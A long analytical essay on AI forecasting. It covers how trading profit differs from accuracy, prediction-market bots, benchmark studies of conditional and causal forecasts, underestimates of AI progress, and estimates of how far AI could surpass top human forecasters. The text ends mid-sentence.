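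### Profit without greater accuracy

A contract on Kalshi or Polymarket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Let m be the price, q the trader's forecast and o the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose the trader buys q − m contracts, betting more when the disagreement is larger and betting against the event when q is below m. The profit is

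(q − m)(o − m) = ½[(q − m)² + (m − o)² − (q − o)²]

The terms on the right are the squared disagreement, the market's Brier score and the trader's Brier score. If D, M and A are their averages over many markets, the average profit is ½(D + M − A), which is positive whenever A − M is less than D. The AIA Forecaster met the same condition, which is why blending its forecasts with the market price gave a more accurate forecast than the price alone, even though the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market.

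A trader can therefore make money while being less accurate than the market, whereas someone who copies the market price earns nothing despite an excellent Brier score. In the earlier example, two events both happened. The market gave them 50% and 90%, and the AI system, which had the worse average Brier score, gave them 80% and 45%. A trader who followed the AI system would gain 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on the first event and lose 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 on the second.

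Fees turn small gains into losses. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a framework for backtesting trading agents, uses Kalshi's fee formula. A trader who accepts an existing offer pays 7% × price × (1 − price) per contract, or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. Buying at 50 cents therefore makes money on average only if the true probability is above 51.75%. A trader who posts an offer instead pays a quarter as much, but may find no one to accept it.

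Profit can also come from strategies that involve hardly any forecasting. Schwarz says the AI systems making money on Polymarket mostly offer to buy and sell at slightly different prices and keep the difference, exploit price gaps between markets, or trade on news before anyone else reacts. He describes one hedge fund that traded on Bitcoin's volatility in the first 300 seconds after a drone strike or an oil embargo. A fund like that needs to judge quickly how disruptive the news is, a much narrower skill than the one ForecastBench measures.

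Gaps between prediction markets can be large. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored forecasters by what an investor would have earned by trading on their probabilities. An investor who believed Polymarket's prices and traded against Kalshi's would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contests, before fees. In the races for governor, the same strategy lost money, and the reverse strategy earned 23 cents per dollar. Presidential results in different states tend to move together, so the 73 cents is closer to the return on one lucky or skilful bet than on many independent ones.

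### Language models with money to trade

*Prediction Arena* (2026) gave language models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. The same ten models had very different results on the two markets, so a model's return on one market is a poor guide to its forecasting skill. Newer models traded with simulated money for three days in March 2026. Simulated trading leaves out the difficulty of finding someone to trade with, and three days is far too short to judge a forecaster.

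One model made 18 trades on Polymarket and won 71.4% of those that settled, which the researchers attributed to its selectivity. That percentage must mean 5 wins out of 7 or 10 out of 14. We also can't tell whether the model made a profit without knowing the prices it paid. A trader who pays 80 cents for each contract and wins 71.4% of the time loses more than 8 cents per contract on average.

Results for shares are similarly uneven. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a backtest in which researchers at Tsinghua University had several models trade Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. The researchers removed all identifying information so that the models couldn't recognise companies whose later performance they had read about in training. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%, against 36.9% for the main index, but a Kimi model lost 24.2%, so an investor who had to choose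 a model in January 2024 could have ended up with either result.

### Why small markets suit bots

No model based on opinion polls would have made money betting against Kalshi's prices in any group of presidential contests, where traders had staked more than $200 million. The one model that clearly beat Kalshi did so on individual House of Representatives seats, in contracts that were six days old and made up less than a thousandth of the trading on Kalshi's election contracts. These were statistical models, but AI forecasters have the same opportunity, because a price that few people have checked is more likely to be wrong.

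There is little money in each such market, however. Suppose an event has a true chance of 20%, and other traders are offering these contracts below 20 cents:

| Price | Contracts on offer | Cost | Expected profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cents | 500 | $60 | $40 |
| 15 cents | 500 | $75 | $25 |
| 18 cents | 1,000 | $180 | $20 |

A trader with $35 buys only contracts priced at 12 cents and expects to gain about 67%. Buying everything in the table costs $315 for an expected gain of $85, or 27%. A trader with $100,000 still can't expect to gain more than $85, because the remaining contracts cost at least what they are worth. Kalshi's fees would reduce that gain by about $18, and more than half of the fees would come from the last thousand contracts.

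A person who needs several hours to find and study this market might reasonably decide it isn't worth it. FutureSearch describes a bot that scans all of the roughly 3,500 events open on Kalshi and spends about 60 cents on each question it forecasts. The bot screens out questions whose answers insiders could know or influence. Six agents, including one that argues for yes and one that argues for no, then research each remaining question, and the bot takes the median of three forecasts. Michigan Public's *They quit their day jobs to bet on current events* (2026) profiles Logan Sudeith, who spends about 100 hours a week on prediction markets. At one hour per event, he would need 35 weeks to cover all 3,500.

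FutureSearch's bot picks the events with the most trading, where prices are harder to beat but a trader can stake more. The company has published hundreds of its real trades, and Schwarz says their profitability "fluctuates wildly". Profits from small markets can't grow for long. Alexander asked Preseen's founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again. The founder said no, because his AI had already made the easy profits on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

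### Who tells the story

Sudeith told the reporter that he had made $100,000 in the previous month. Reporters and conference-goers want to hear from people like him and hear much less from the traders on the other side of those bets, so it is hard to judge how common such success is, for people or for bots.

If the founder's figures are right, a rough calculation suggests that the Kalshi gain was probably not just luck. Fair bets leave a gambler's average wealth unchanged, so someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. If 57,000 people each started with $35 and kept staking everything, about one would succeed, and that person's result would attract attention. But success would mean doubling the money almost 16 times in a row, and few gamblers keep staking everything for that long. The founder's advantage may have come partly from speed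 or coverage instead of better probabilities.

Secrecy would also hide any successes. Alexander suspects that the best superforecasters can beat the stock market, and points out that hedge funds such as Bridgewater keep trying to hire them. Schwarz has spoken to several funds and says it isn't clear that they can. If a fund had found a way, he doesn't think outsiders would hear about it.

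## Conditional questions, AI progress and use in decisions

Contests and tests so far have mostly used questions about whether a single event would happen within a few weeks or months. People making decisions more often want to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic offer these conditional forecasts, but researchers know much less about how accurate they are.

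### Conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the probability of an event B. A conditional forecast gives the probability of B if another event A happens, written P(B | A). A causal forecast gives the probability of B if somebody makes A happen, written P(B | do(A)). Comparing this probability with the probability of B if somebody prevents A shows whether A affects how likely B is. Conditional and causal forecasts can differ widely when A and B have a common cause.

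Alexander imagines someone asking in 2025 whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. A bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and might also last into 2027, so the answer could be yes even if the Democrats did not harm the economy.

Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy is bad on election day. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. A bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad a year later and a good one has a 20% chance, whoever wins. The Democrats then win 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 56% of the time, and in 0.32/0.56 = 57% of those cases the economy was already bad. This gives

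P(bad economy in 2027 | Democrats win) = 0.57 × 0.70 + 0.43 × 0.20 = 0.49

The same calculation gives 29% if the Republicans win. But the winner doesn't affect the risk, so the causal forecast is 40% for either party, the same as the plain forecast. A voter who took the conditional forecasts as advice would think that electing Democrats raised the risk by 20 percentage points.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports two estimates by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 of the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The estimate was 62% if the United States passed a law in 2026 to pause the training of the most advanced AI models, and 8% if it didn't. The model's explanation for the gap was that Congress had only a 1.5% chance of passing such a law, and would probably do so only after a shock that also caused damage. On that explanation, the gap doesn't show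 that a pause would make the damage about eight times as likely, though most people would read it that way. Weighting the two estimates by the chances of the law passing and not passing gives an overall forecast of about 9%. If the pause itself had no effect on the damage, a forecast of what the law would cause would be about 9% with or without it.

The people Alexander spoke to at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested building a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the election example, a forecaster could compare only cases in which the economy was already bad. The forecast is then 70% whoever wins, which correctly shows no effect. Ten such yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, far too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI system. The method works only if the forecaster includes every important common cause and leaves out anything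 that A changes. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this and that nobody has studied how well it works.

FutureSearch's own, simpler method is to tell its system to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to forecast the outcome of each option, allowing for how other people would react. The company recommends this only when one identifiable person is deciding, supplies the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A foundation choosing whether to fund a project usually meets these conditions, but a pause passed by Congress doesn't, and FutureSearch says it hasn't fixed the problem in that example. It judges the method by reading the system's explanations, which is weak evidence, particularly from a company that sells the service.

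Better evidence is hard to get. Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, which for Opus 5's 62% would happen about once in 67 tries. They can't directly score a causal comparison in the real world, because only one of the two branches happens.

### Replaying a strategy game

Alexander reports that about a year before his November 2026 essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that they seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. He doesn't name the study, and the institute doesn't appear to have published it separately. The closest published result is from Karger and colleagues, who found that the models they tested in 2024 did worst on questions about whether two events would both happen. Those questions are related to conditional ones, because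 P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), but they don't test conditional forecasting itself. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

The institute avoids the scoring problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which rival countries build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Researchers can save a game and replay it from the same point as often as they like, so they can see what happens both with and without a single change.

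Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) reported some first trials in June in *ForecastBench-Sim* and described them as demonstrations. They took games saved at turn 60 and either gave one civilisation 500 gold or switched its government to a republic. For all nine models in the trials, telling the model about the change brought its forecasts closer to the outcome on average. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much worse. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions, 0.165 when the prompt included a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 when the prompt included the switch to a republic. The researchers take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change rather than to the word "if". But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the model hardly seems to have understood what a republic would do.

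In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed eight games 1,000 times each from turn 60 to turn 210 for *ForecastBench-Sim*, a longer paper with the same short title. If an event happened in 300 of a game's replays, its true probability was 30%. They scored each forecast by its squared difference from that probability, which removes the luck of a single outcome.

For the conditional questions, 24 language models read a report on the game at turn 60 and estimated the probability of an event. The researchers then revealed one true fact about what happened later and asked again. The correct answer was how often the event happened in the replays where that fact was true. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often adjusted them by the wrong amount,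 and their second forecasts were on average no better than their first.

For example, suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event 30%, and a new fact raises the true probability to 40%. Raising the forecast to 70% moves it in the right direction, but its squared error against the true probability is then 0.09, compared with 0.01 for staying at 30%. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) similarly found that its much smaller models were better at judging whether a real news story should raise or lower a forecast than at giving well-calibrated probabilities.

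These are the average squared errors on the Freeciv conditional questions:

| Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Language models, after learning the fact | 0.119 |
| Base rate from the other games | 0.064 |
| True probability before learning the fact | 0.015 |

The last row suggests that conditional reasoning wasn't the models' main problem. Someone who knew the event's original probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015, so most of the models' error probably came from misjudging that original probability. No model beat the base rate on these questions or on ordinary ones with probabilities between 5% and 95%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the base rate used results from other games that the models hadn't seen. The models also ran mostly on their lowest reasoning settings and without a scaffold, so the result is weak evidence about systems like Cassi's or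 Preseen's.

For causal questions, the November paper used an epidemic simulator instead of Freeciv. The models forecast infections among 5,000 simulated people after 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. This baseline was easy to beat, because the prompt included the vaccine's effect, a 95% cut in the risk from each exposure. The prompt also presented the vaccination as a given, so the models had no reason to treat it as a sign that the epidemic was getting worse. The test therefore can't show whether a model would avoid the confusion in the AI pause example.

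Alexander had described the Freeciv project as a way to learn how well AI distinguishes plain, conditional and causal forecasts. Neither paper compares all three in the same games. There is also no useful human standard yet. Ten people tried 24 of the questions in the June study, and their combined forecast scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 earned by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

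### Growth that suddenly stops

Many decisions depend on what quantities such as case numbers or house prices will be months or years ahead. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models gave worse long-range forecasts when a quantity grew faster and faster and then turned down. This happened with COVID-19 cases, US house prices in the 2000s and prices during hyperinflation. On American measles records from 1928 to 1962, more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 16 and 20 weeks ahead.

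In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 gave figures roughly seven million times too high, even after writing that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation. A yes-or-no question about whether prices will pass a certain level would hide most of that error, because a forecast just above the level and one millions of times higher could get the same score.

The institute's November paper partly conflicts with this finding. In its Freeciv games, more capable models did better on numerical questions at every distance, although its forecasts went only 150 turns ahead, compared with 210 in the earlier study. The models also tended to set their upper estimates too low. At 150 turns, the result was above a model's 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have been at most 25%. So it is still unclear whether more capable models will reduce this problem or worsen it.

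### Forecasts of AI progress

According to Alexander, top human and AI superforecasters have both underestimated AI's progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced a $1 million prize for each of these seven famous mathematical problems in 2000.

In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

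A forecaster starting from a base rate would have estimated roughly 5%. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since 2000, or about 4% a year for any solution. But in nearly all of those years, no AI system could have made a serious attempt.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He included his own, some of which he had made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel:

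| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
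| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts came closer. Company leaders tended to be slightly too optimistic.

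Some forecasts were right, including most forecasters' expectation that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now. In a 2025 podcast mentioned by Bastani and colleagues, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. The institute announced likely parity on its benchmark the following July, only a few months earlier than its own trend line had projected.

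### One miss and a series of misses

Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so the Millennium forecast alone is fairly weak evidence of bad forecasting. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the forecasters seriously underestimated AI, so that events they rated at 5% really happened 30% of the time. Otherwise they were well calibrated. After one miss, the probability that they were seriously underestimating AI rises from 10% to

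(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.40

A second, independent miss would raise it to 80%. The question's exact wording also matters, and Alexander doesn't give it. If the question required official recognition of a solution by December, it could still resolve as no.

However, forecasts of AI progress are far from independent, because faster progress raises test scores, revenue and the chance of solving a Millennium problem together. Suppose forecasts give median estimates for six measures, each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the measures were independent, the chance of AI beating all six estimates would be 1 in 64. If they all depended entirely on the overall pace of progress, it would be 1 in 2. The rows in Todd's table are therefore not all separate surprises.

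Misses in the same direction year after year are stronger evidence of bias, because forecasters have had time to learn from the earlier ones. Todd says he learned from his. Early in 2025, he often set his estimates halfway between the older, slower trend and a faster one that had begun in 2024. By the end of the year he had stopped, and his forecasts became more accurate. The same correction would make forecasts too high if progress slowed.

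### Threats to American democracy

In summer 2026, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, used AI forecasters to help forecast possible threats to democracy, such as the president suspending the right to challenge imprisonment in court. Its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compared forecasts from 568 political scientists, Metaculus users, and the AI systems of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

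The AI forecasters helped most by finding events that had already happened. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign while on active duty or soon after leaving it. Metaculus users gave this a 7% chance, while Preseen's system gave it 100% and FutureSearch's gave it 99%. Both systems had found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress in January, and Metaculus resolved the question as yes. FutureSearch's research also led Metaculus to resolve as yes a question about a government contract for a company that had donated to a group linked to the president. Metaculus cancelled a third question, about mergers, after cases cited by the two systems led it to discover that the question's criteria were faulty.

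On four other questions, at least one of these systems gave a high probability based on an interpretation of past events that Bright Line Watch didn't accept. Preseen's system gave a 98% probability that a state would no longer have its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus users gave 3%. An AI forecaster can save people a lot of searching, but somebody still has to check whether what it finds meets the question's criteria.

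Much of the disagreement was about whether events had already happened. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecasts was 0.30 for 2025–2026, but 0.88 for 2027–2028, when no event could have happened yet. One disagreement about the future was whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The AI forecasters gave this 26% to 42%, and Metaculus users gave it 17%. The political scientists' forecast was 14% after an adjustment for their past pessimism. The report came out before the November elections, so it couldn't score these forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates the forecasts from 16 June for Mantic to 11 August for Metaculus, so the forecasters also had different information.

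Bright Line Watch also asked some conditional questions. The political scientists gave a 79% chance of charges if the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile Democrat in 2027 or 2028. Multiplying this by their adjusted forecast of about 49% for the announcement itself gives an overall chance of 39%. Preseen's system gave 34% and FutureSearch's gave 36%. In one explanation, FutureSearch's system failed to assume that the event in question had happened. The political scientists may have made the same mistake, but they didn't have to explain their answers.

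Readers could easily mistake another of the conditional forecasts for a causal one. The political scientists expected American democracy to rate 49 out of 100 in 2032 if a Republican endorsed by Donald Trump wins the 2028 presidential election, and 67 if a Republican without his endorsement wins. Some of that gap may come from how the two would govern. But a Republican might be able to win without the endorsement only if Trump had already lost influence, and that loss of influence could itself raise the rating.

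### What a cheap forecast is worth

Alexander paid $8 for a forecast from FutureSearch's system, which gave the rate of colds a 7% chance of halving by 2040. He estimates that a team of human superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. The team would spend part of that time agreeing on what the question means, since halving the number of colds isn't the same as halving the number of people who catch one in a year.

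Preseen's 8.8% and the human superforecaster's 5% to 10% were close to this, but the two AI systems probably used many of the same sources and may have used similar language models, so they could make the same mistake. The outcome in 2040 will be almost no help in judging which forecast was better, because if the true chance is 8.8%, forecasting 7% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0003.

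A donor also can't decide from the 7% alone whether to support the project that prompted the question. The donor needs to know how much the money would change the chance of success, and the 7% includes the possibility that somebody else finds a solution.

Alexander ignored another forecast that he had paid for. According to Astral Codex Ten, he asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it 1% and Preseen's gave it 2.2%, although his own movement was putting a lot of money and effort into the idea. He kept his hopes because he thought the systems were probably not good at such unusual questions, and because AI experts had been better than superforecasters at forecasting AI in the past. Todd's comparison gives some support to the second reason. Alexander admitted that it looked bad to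 reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his views. Whether the spending is a mistake depends on how valuable a treaty would be and how much the campaign makes one more likely, so a low probability isn't enough to show that it is.

### Doing the forecasting oneself

De Neufville thinks that cheap, detailed answers could make forecasting useful to everyone who has to make decisions. Harford objects that people also benefit from doing the work. He compares relying on AI forecasts to having an LLM write an essay, which may be excellent but doesn't make the person who asked for it think the subject through. A good scenario-planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers consider possible futures together. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. He also worries that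 forecasts can influence the events they describe, especially if very powerful companies control the systems that make them.

Harford's objection matters most when an AI forecast replaces work people would otherwise have done. Nobody was going to assemble a panel of experts for Alexander's question about colds, so he lost nothing by asking an AI. A government department that stops holding planning exercises would lose more. Its officials might also find it easier to dismiss a number they hadn't worked out themselves, as Alexander did with the treaty.

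*How should policymakers use forecasting* (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026) describes a June conference at which Karger argued that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about. Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, wanted predictions to inform decisions but people to remain responsible for those decisions. Both proposals leave people with some of the thinking that Harford wants to protect. Officials could do more of that thinking themselves by making their own forecasts before looking at the machine's, but they would then save much less time.

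## Whether forecasting accuracy can go far beyond the best people

If AI forecasters stay about as accurate as the best people, their main advantages will be price and speed, but if they become far more accurate, decision-makers will lose much more by ignoring them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think the best people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error, which is the error that comes from chance in the events themselves.

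Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become much better at forecasting than the best people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander says that of their predictions, this is the one he has thought about longest without finding a decisive refutation, but he puts the chance that AI will go well past the best people at about 70%. He also treats forecasting as a test of their similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI levels off at the human standard in forecasting, he thinks they may be right about persuasion too.

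Daniel Reeves takes a third position in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting over the next couple of years, but eventually far better at most other things. He thinks a plateau in forecasting would reveal little about AI in general, and compares it to AI failing to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck.

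Part of the disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people lose to machines at chess because people are slow, but consider speed irrelevant to most tasks. De Neufville thinks fast research is the machines' main advantage in forecasting. Who is right depends on how much a forecast improves with more research.

### The limit for a perfectly informed forecaster

Suppose a person gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events, and 80 of them happen. The person is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16. There are at least two explanations for this result:

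- Every event really had an 80% chance. Nobody could expect to beat 0.16, however much they knew.
- Fifty of the events had a 95% chance and the other fifty had a 65% chance. A forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would average (0.0475 + 0.2275)/2, or about 0.138.

Even in the second case, the perfectly informed forecaster is a long way from a score of 0, because about 20 events still fail to happen and nobody can know which. The same limit applies to Metaculus's baseline score, the logarithmic scale from 0 to 100 on which Mantic tested its trained model. Metaculus notes that a perfect forecaster expects to score 0 on events with a true chance of 50%, and 100 only on events that are certain. If the true chance is p, the highest possible expected score is

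100 × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

This gives 7 for a 65% chance, 28 for 80%, 71 for 95% and 92 for 99%. In the example, the person scores 28, and the forecaster who can separate the groups averages 39.

The person's record looks the same in both cases, so human scores alone can't show how close people are to the limit. Room for improvement can be shown only by a forecaster who does better. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people have minor weaknesses such as poor calibration, and say it isn't clear how much allowance to make for them. But the person in the example has no calibration error, so the extra accuracy comes entirely from better distinguishing likelier events from less likely ones.

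Some evidence suggests that the remaining error is not all chance. In a backtest, blending the AIA Forecaster's probabilities with market prices gave a Brier score about 4% lower than that of market prices alone, so at least that much of the market's error seems to have been avoidable. The result doesn't show how much more error a better forecaster could remove.

### Markets against simple models in 2010

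Reeves bases his view partly on a study he co-wrote at Yahoo. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) measured how much better prediction markets were than much simpler methods, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

For football, the simplest model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, because home teams had won 58% of the time. A slightly better model added to that 58% half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. If the home team had won 75% of its games and the visitors 50%, the model gave the home team a 70.5% chance (58 + 12.5). The researchers also converted the forecasts into predicted winning margins.

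For films, the crudest model predicted that every film would earn the average, $8.1 million. The better model used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opened. Earnings range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions, so the researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale.

Their main measure was root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. For yes-or-no forecasts, this is the square root of the Brier score.

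| | Crudest model | Simple model | Market | Market's gain over simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football (points in the game) | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 3% |
| Baseball (chance of a home win) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | none after rounding |
| Films (logarithm of takings) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 6% |

An average of forecasts from an online football contest came within 1% of the market. The researchers concluded that extra information soon stops helping much, since two or three facts provided nearly all the predictive power. They doubted that gains of a few percent would matter in politics or business, where a forecast is only one part of a decision.

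The film errors are larger than the paper suggests. It describes the market as off by about 65% on average, but an error of 0.65 on a natural logarithmic scale means a prediction was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.9. The simple model was typically off by a factor of 2.0 and the crudest model by a factor of 6.7.

Reeves now compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather, where small unknowns grow until they outweigh everything else. The study is consistent with that view but doesn't measure the limit on accuracy. When a market and a simple model do about equally well, both may be near the best possible score, or both may lack the same information.

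### Alexander's reply about sport

Alexander's main reply is that people design sports to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a game whose winner they already knew. Even a large advance in forecasting looks small in such a contest.

He also points out that the football market's gain was half the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were (0.4 against 0.8). The figures are correct, but he calls them percentage points when they are points on the scoreboard. The same comparison weakens his argument when applied to films, which nobody designs to be unpredictable. Data on screens and searches cut the error by 1.21, and the market cut it by only another 0.04, about a thirtieth as much. Films are therefore better evidence than football for rapidly diminishing returns, though 97 films is a small sample.

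Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams. They looked separately at games between a team that had won at least nine of its last 16 and one that had lost at least nine, which made up 37% of the data. The crudest model's error rose from 14.5 to 15.1 points. The two markets had errors of 13.0 and 13.2, and the simple model 13.5, so the markets' errors were still only 2% to 4% smaller than the simple model's.

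However, many of these games weren't very lopsided. If a team with nine wins and seven losses visited one with seven wins and nine losses, the simple model would give the home team 58 − 6.25, or about 52%, which is almost a coin toss. The check shows that the result isn't confined to the most even games, but it provides little evidence about events with a 2% or 98% chance.

Questions with nearly certain answers are common in geopolitics. Alexander's example is whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month. He calculates that sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's Pros beat it by 0.13 on their questions. The first figure agrees with the study, since 0.25 − 0.46² is 0.038. The difference shows that geopolitical questions are easier than football games. It doesn't show that forecasters can become more accurate, because anyone who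 knows that the United States almost never bombs Canada gets most of the improvement over 50% on that question.

Alexander suggests that some questions may involve almost no chance. For example, somebody who fully understood AI and economics might know whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. But the answer also depends on what governments, companies and voters do when they see it coming. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* makes this point about political forecasting in general. It concludes that political forecasts will stay less accurate than weather forecasts, because governments react to one another's moves, while carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain. That could be true even if AI became much better than people at both kinds of forecasting.

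### Three estimates of a ceiling

Alexander then guesses how high accuracy could go. He uses a version of Metaculus's forecasting score, which Metaculus calculates from differences in logarithmic scores, with GPT-4o set to 0. His reference points are 20 for the best general model, 30 for the best specialised AI forecaster, 35 for the Pros and 100 for a perfect score. The leaderboard in Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* supports two of these, since its top score is 36.00 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 19.54. He admits he guessed others using rough calculations that relied increasingly on AI.

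His most important guess is that the best human team, a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety, scores 40 to 50. The 50 comes from the team's own track record page, which he describes as something of an advertisement. A reviewer of his draft suggested 40 for messier real-world conditions.

Each of his three ceilings assumes that AI's lead over the best people will match an earlier advance:

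- **From a simple model to a market.** AI reduces the best team's error by as much as markets did in the 2010 study. Alexander gets 56.
- **From the Pros to Samotsvety.** AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals. This gives 65.
- **From human to computer chess.** Computers can now give top players an advantage of about 2.4 pawns and still win. Alexander rounds this to three, which he says is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Applying that to forecasting, he gets about 85.

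He doesn't show his working, but most of it can be reconstructed. The best team starts at 50, which is 50 points short of perfect. If Brier scores fall in proportion to that distance, a 6% lower RMSE shrinks the distance by 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%, which gives 55.8. The second ceiling is 50 + 15, or 65. The third doesn't quite fit, because 50 + 3 × 15 is 95. Replacing the 3 with the unrounded 2.4 gives 86.

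All three figures therefore seem to use the higher score for Samotsvety. The lower one changes them considerably:

| Comparison | Alexander's ceiling | Samotsvety at 50 | Samotsvety at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model to market | 56 | 56 | 47 |
| Pros to Samotsvety | 65 | 65 | 45 |
| Human to computer chess | 85 | 86 to 95 | 52 to 55 |

In the last column, the first two ceilings are only 5 to 7 points above the best human team, which is close to what Reeves calls "slightly superhuman". Whether these estimates support Alexander's view or his opponent's depends on a single uncertain number.

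The comparisons are also guesses, since the next advance may not be as large as an earlier one. Chess is the weakest of the three. Some of Alexander's draft readers objected that a chess program can train on millions of games against itself. He replied that he was asking how far people are from perfect play, not how easily AI could get there. But chess involves no chance and both players can see the whole board, so people could be far from perfect at chess and still be close to the limit of accuracy in forecasting elections.

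### From a score to a probability

To illustrate these ceilings, Alexander imagines a prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens. He assumes the market's traders are between the Pros and Samotsvety in skill. He says an AI at the first, second or third ceiling would, on average, have given the event 54%, 56% or 62%.

He gives no formula for this either. On a plain logarithmic scale, moving from 50% to 54% gains 100 × ln(0.54/0.50), or 7.7 points, and the other two moves gain 11.3 and 21.5. If the market's traders score 42.5, halfway between 35 and 50, his ceilings are 13.5, 22.5 and 42.5 points above them. The gains implied by his probabilities are only about half as large as those gaps.

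The likely reason is that Alexander's scale is stretched. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who is always certain and right scores 100 × ln 2, or 69 points, more than one who always says 50%. Alexander puts these two forecasters at 100 and −20, a gap of 120. Shrinking the three leads in the same proportion gives 54%, 57% and 64%, close to his figures. His probabilities are therefore reasonable conversions of his ceilings, but they rest on the same guesswork.

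A rise from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, partly because the average hides how far the AI's forecasts would be from the market's. The AI doesn't know in advance which events will happen, so it sometimes moves the wrong way. Suppose the market gives 50% to a large number of events, and the AI correctly divides them into two equal groups with chances of 64% and 36%. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second. The AI's average forecast for them is

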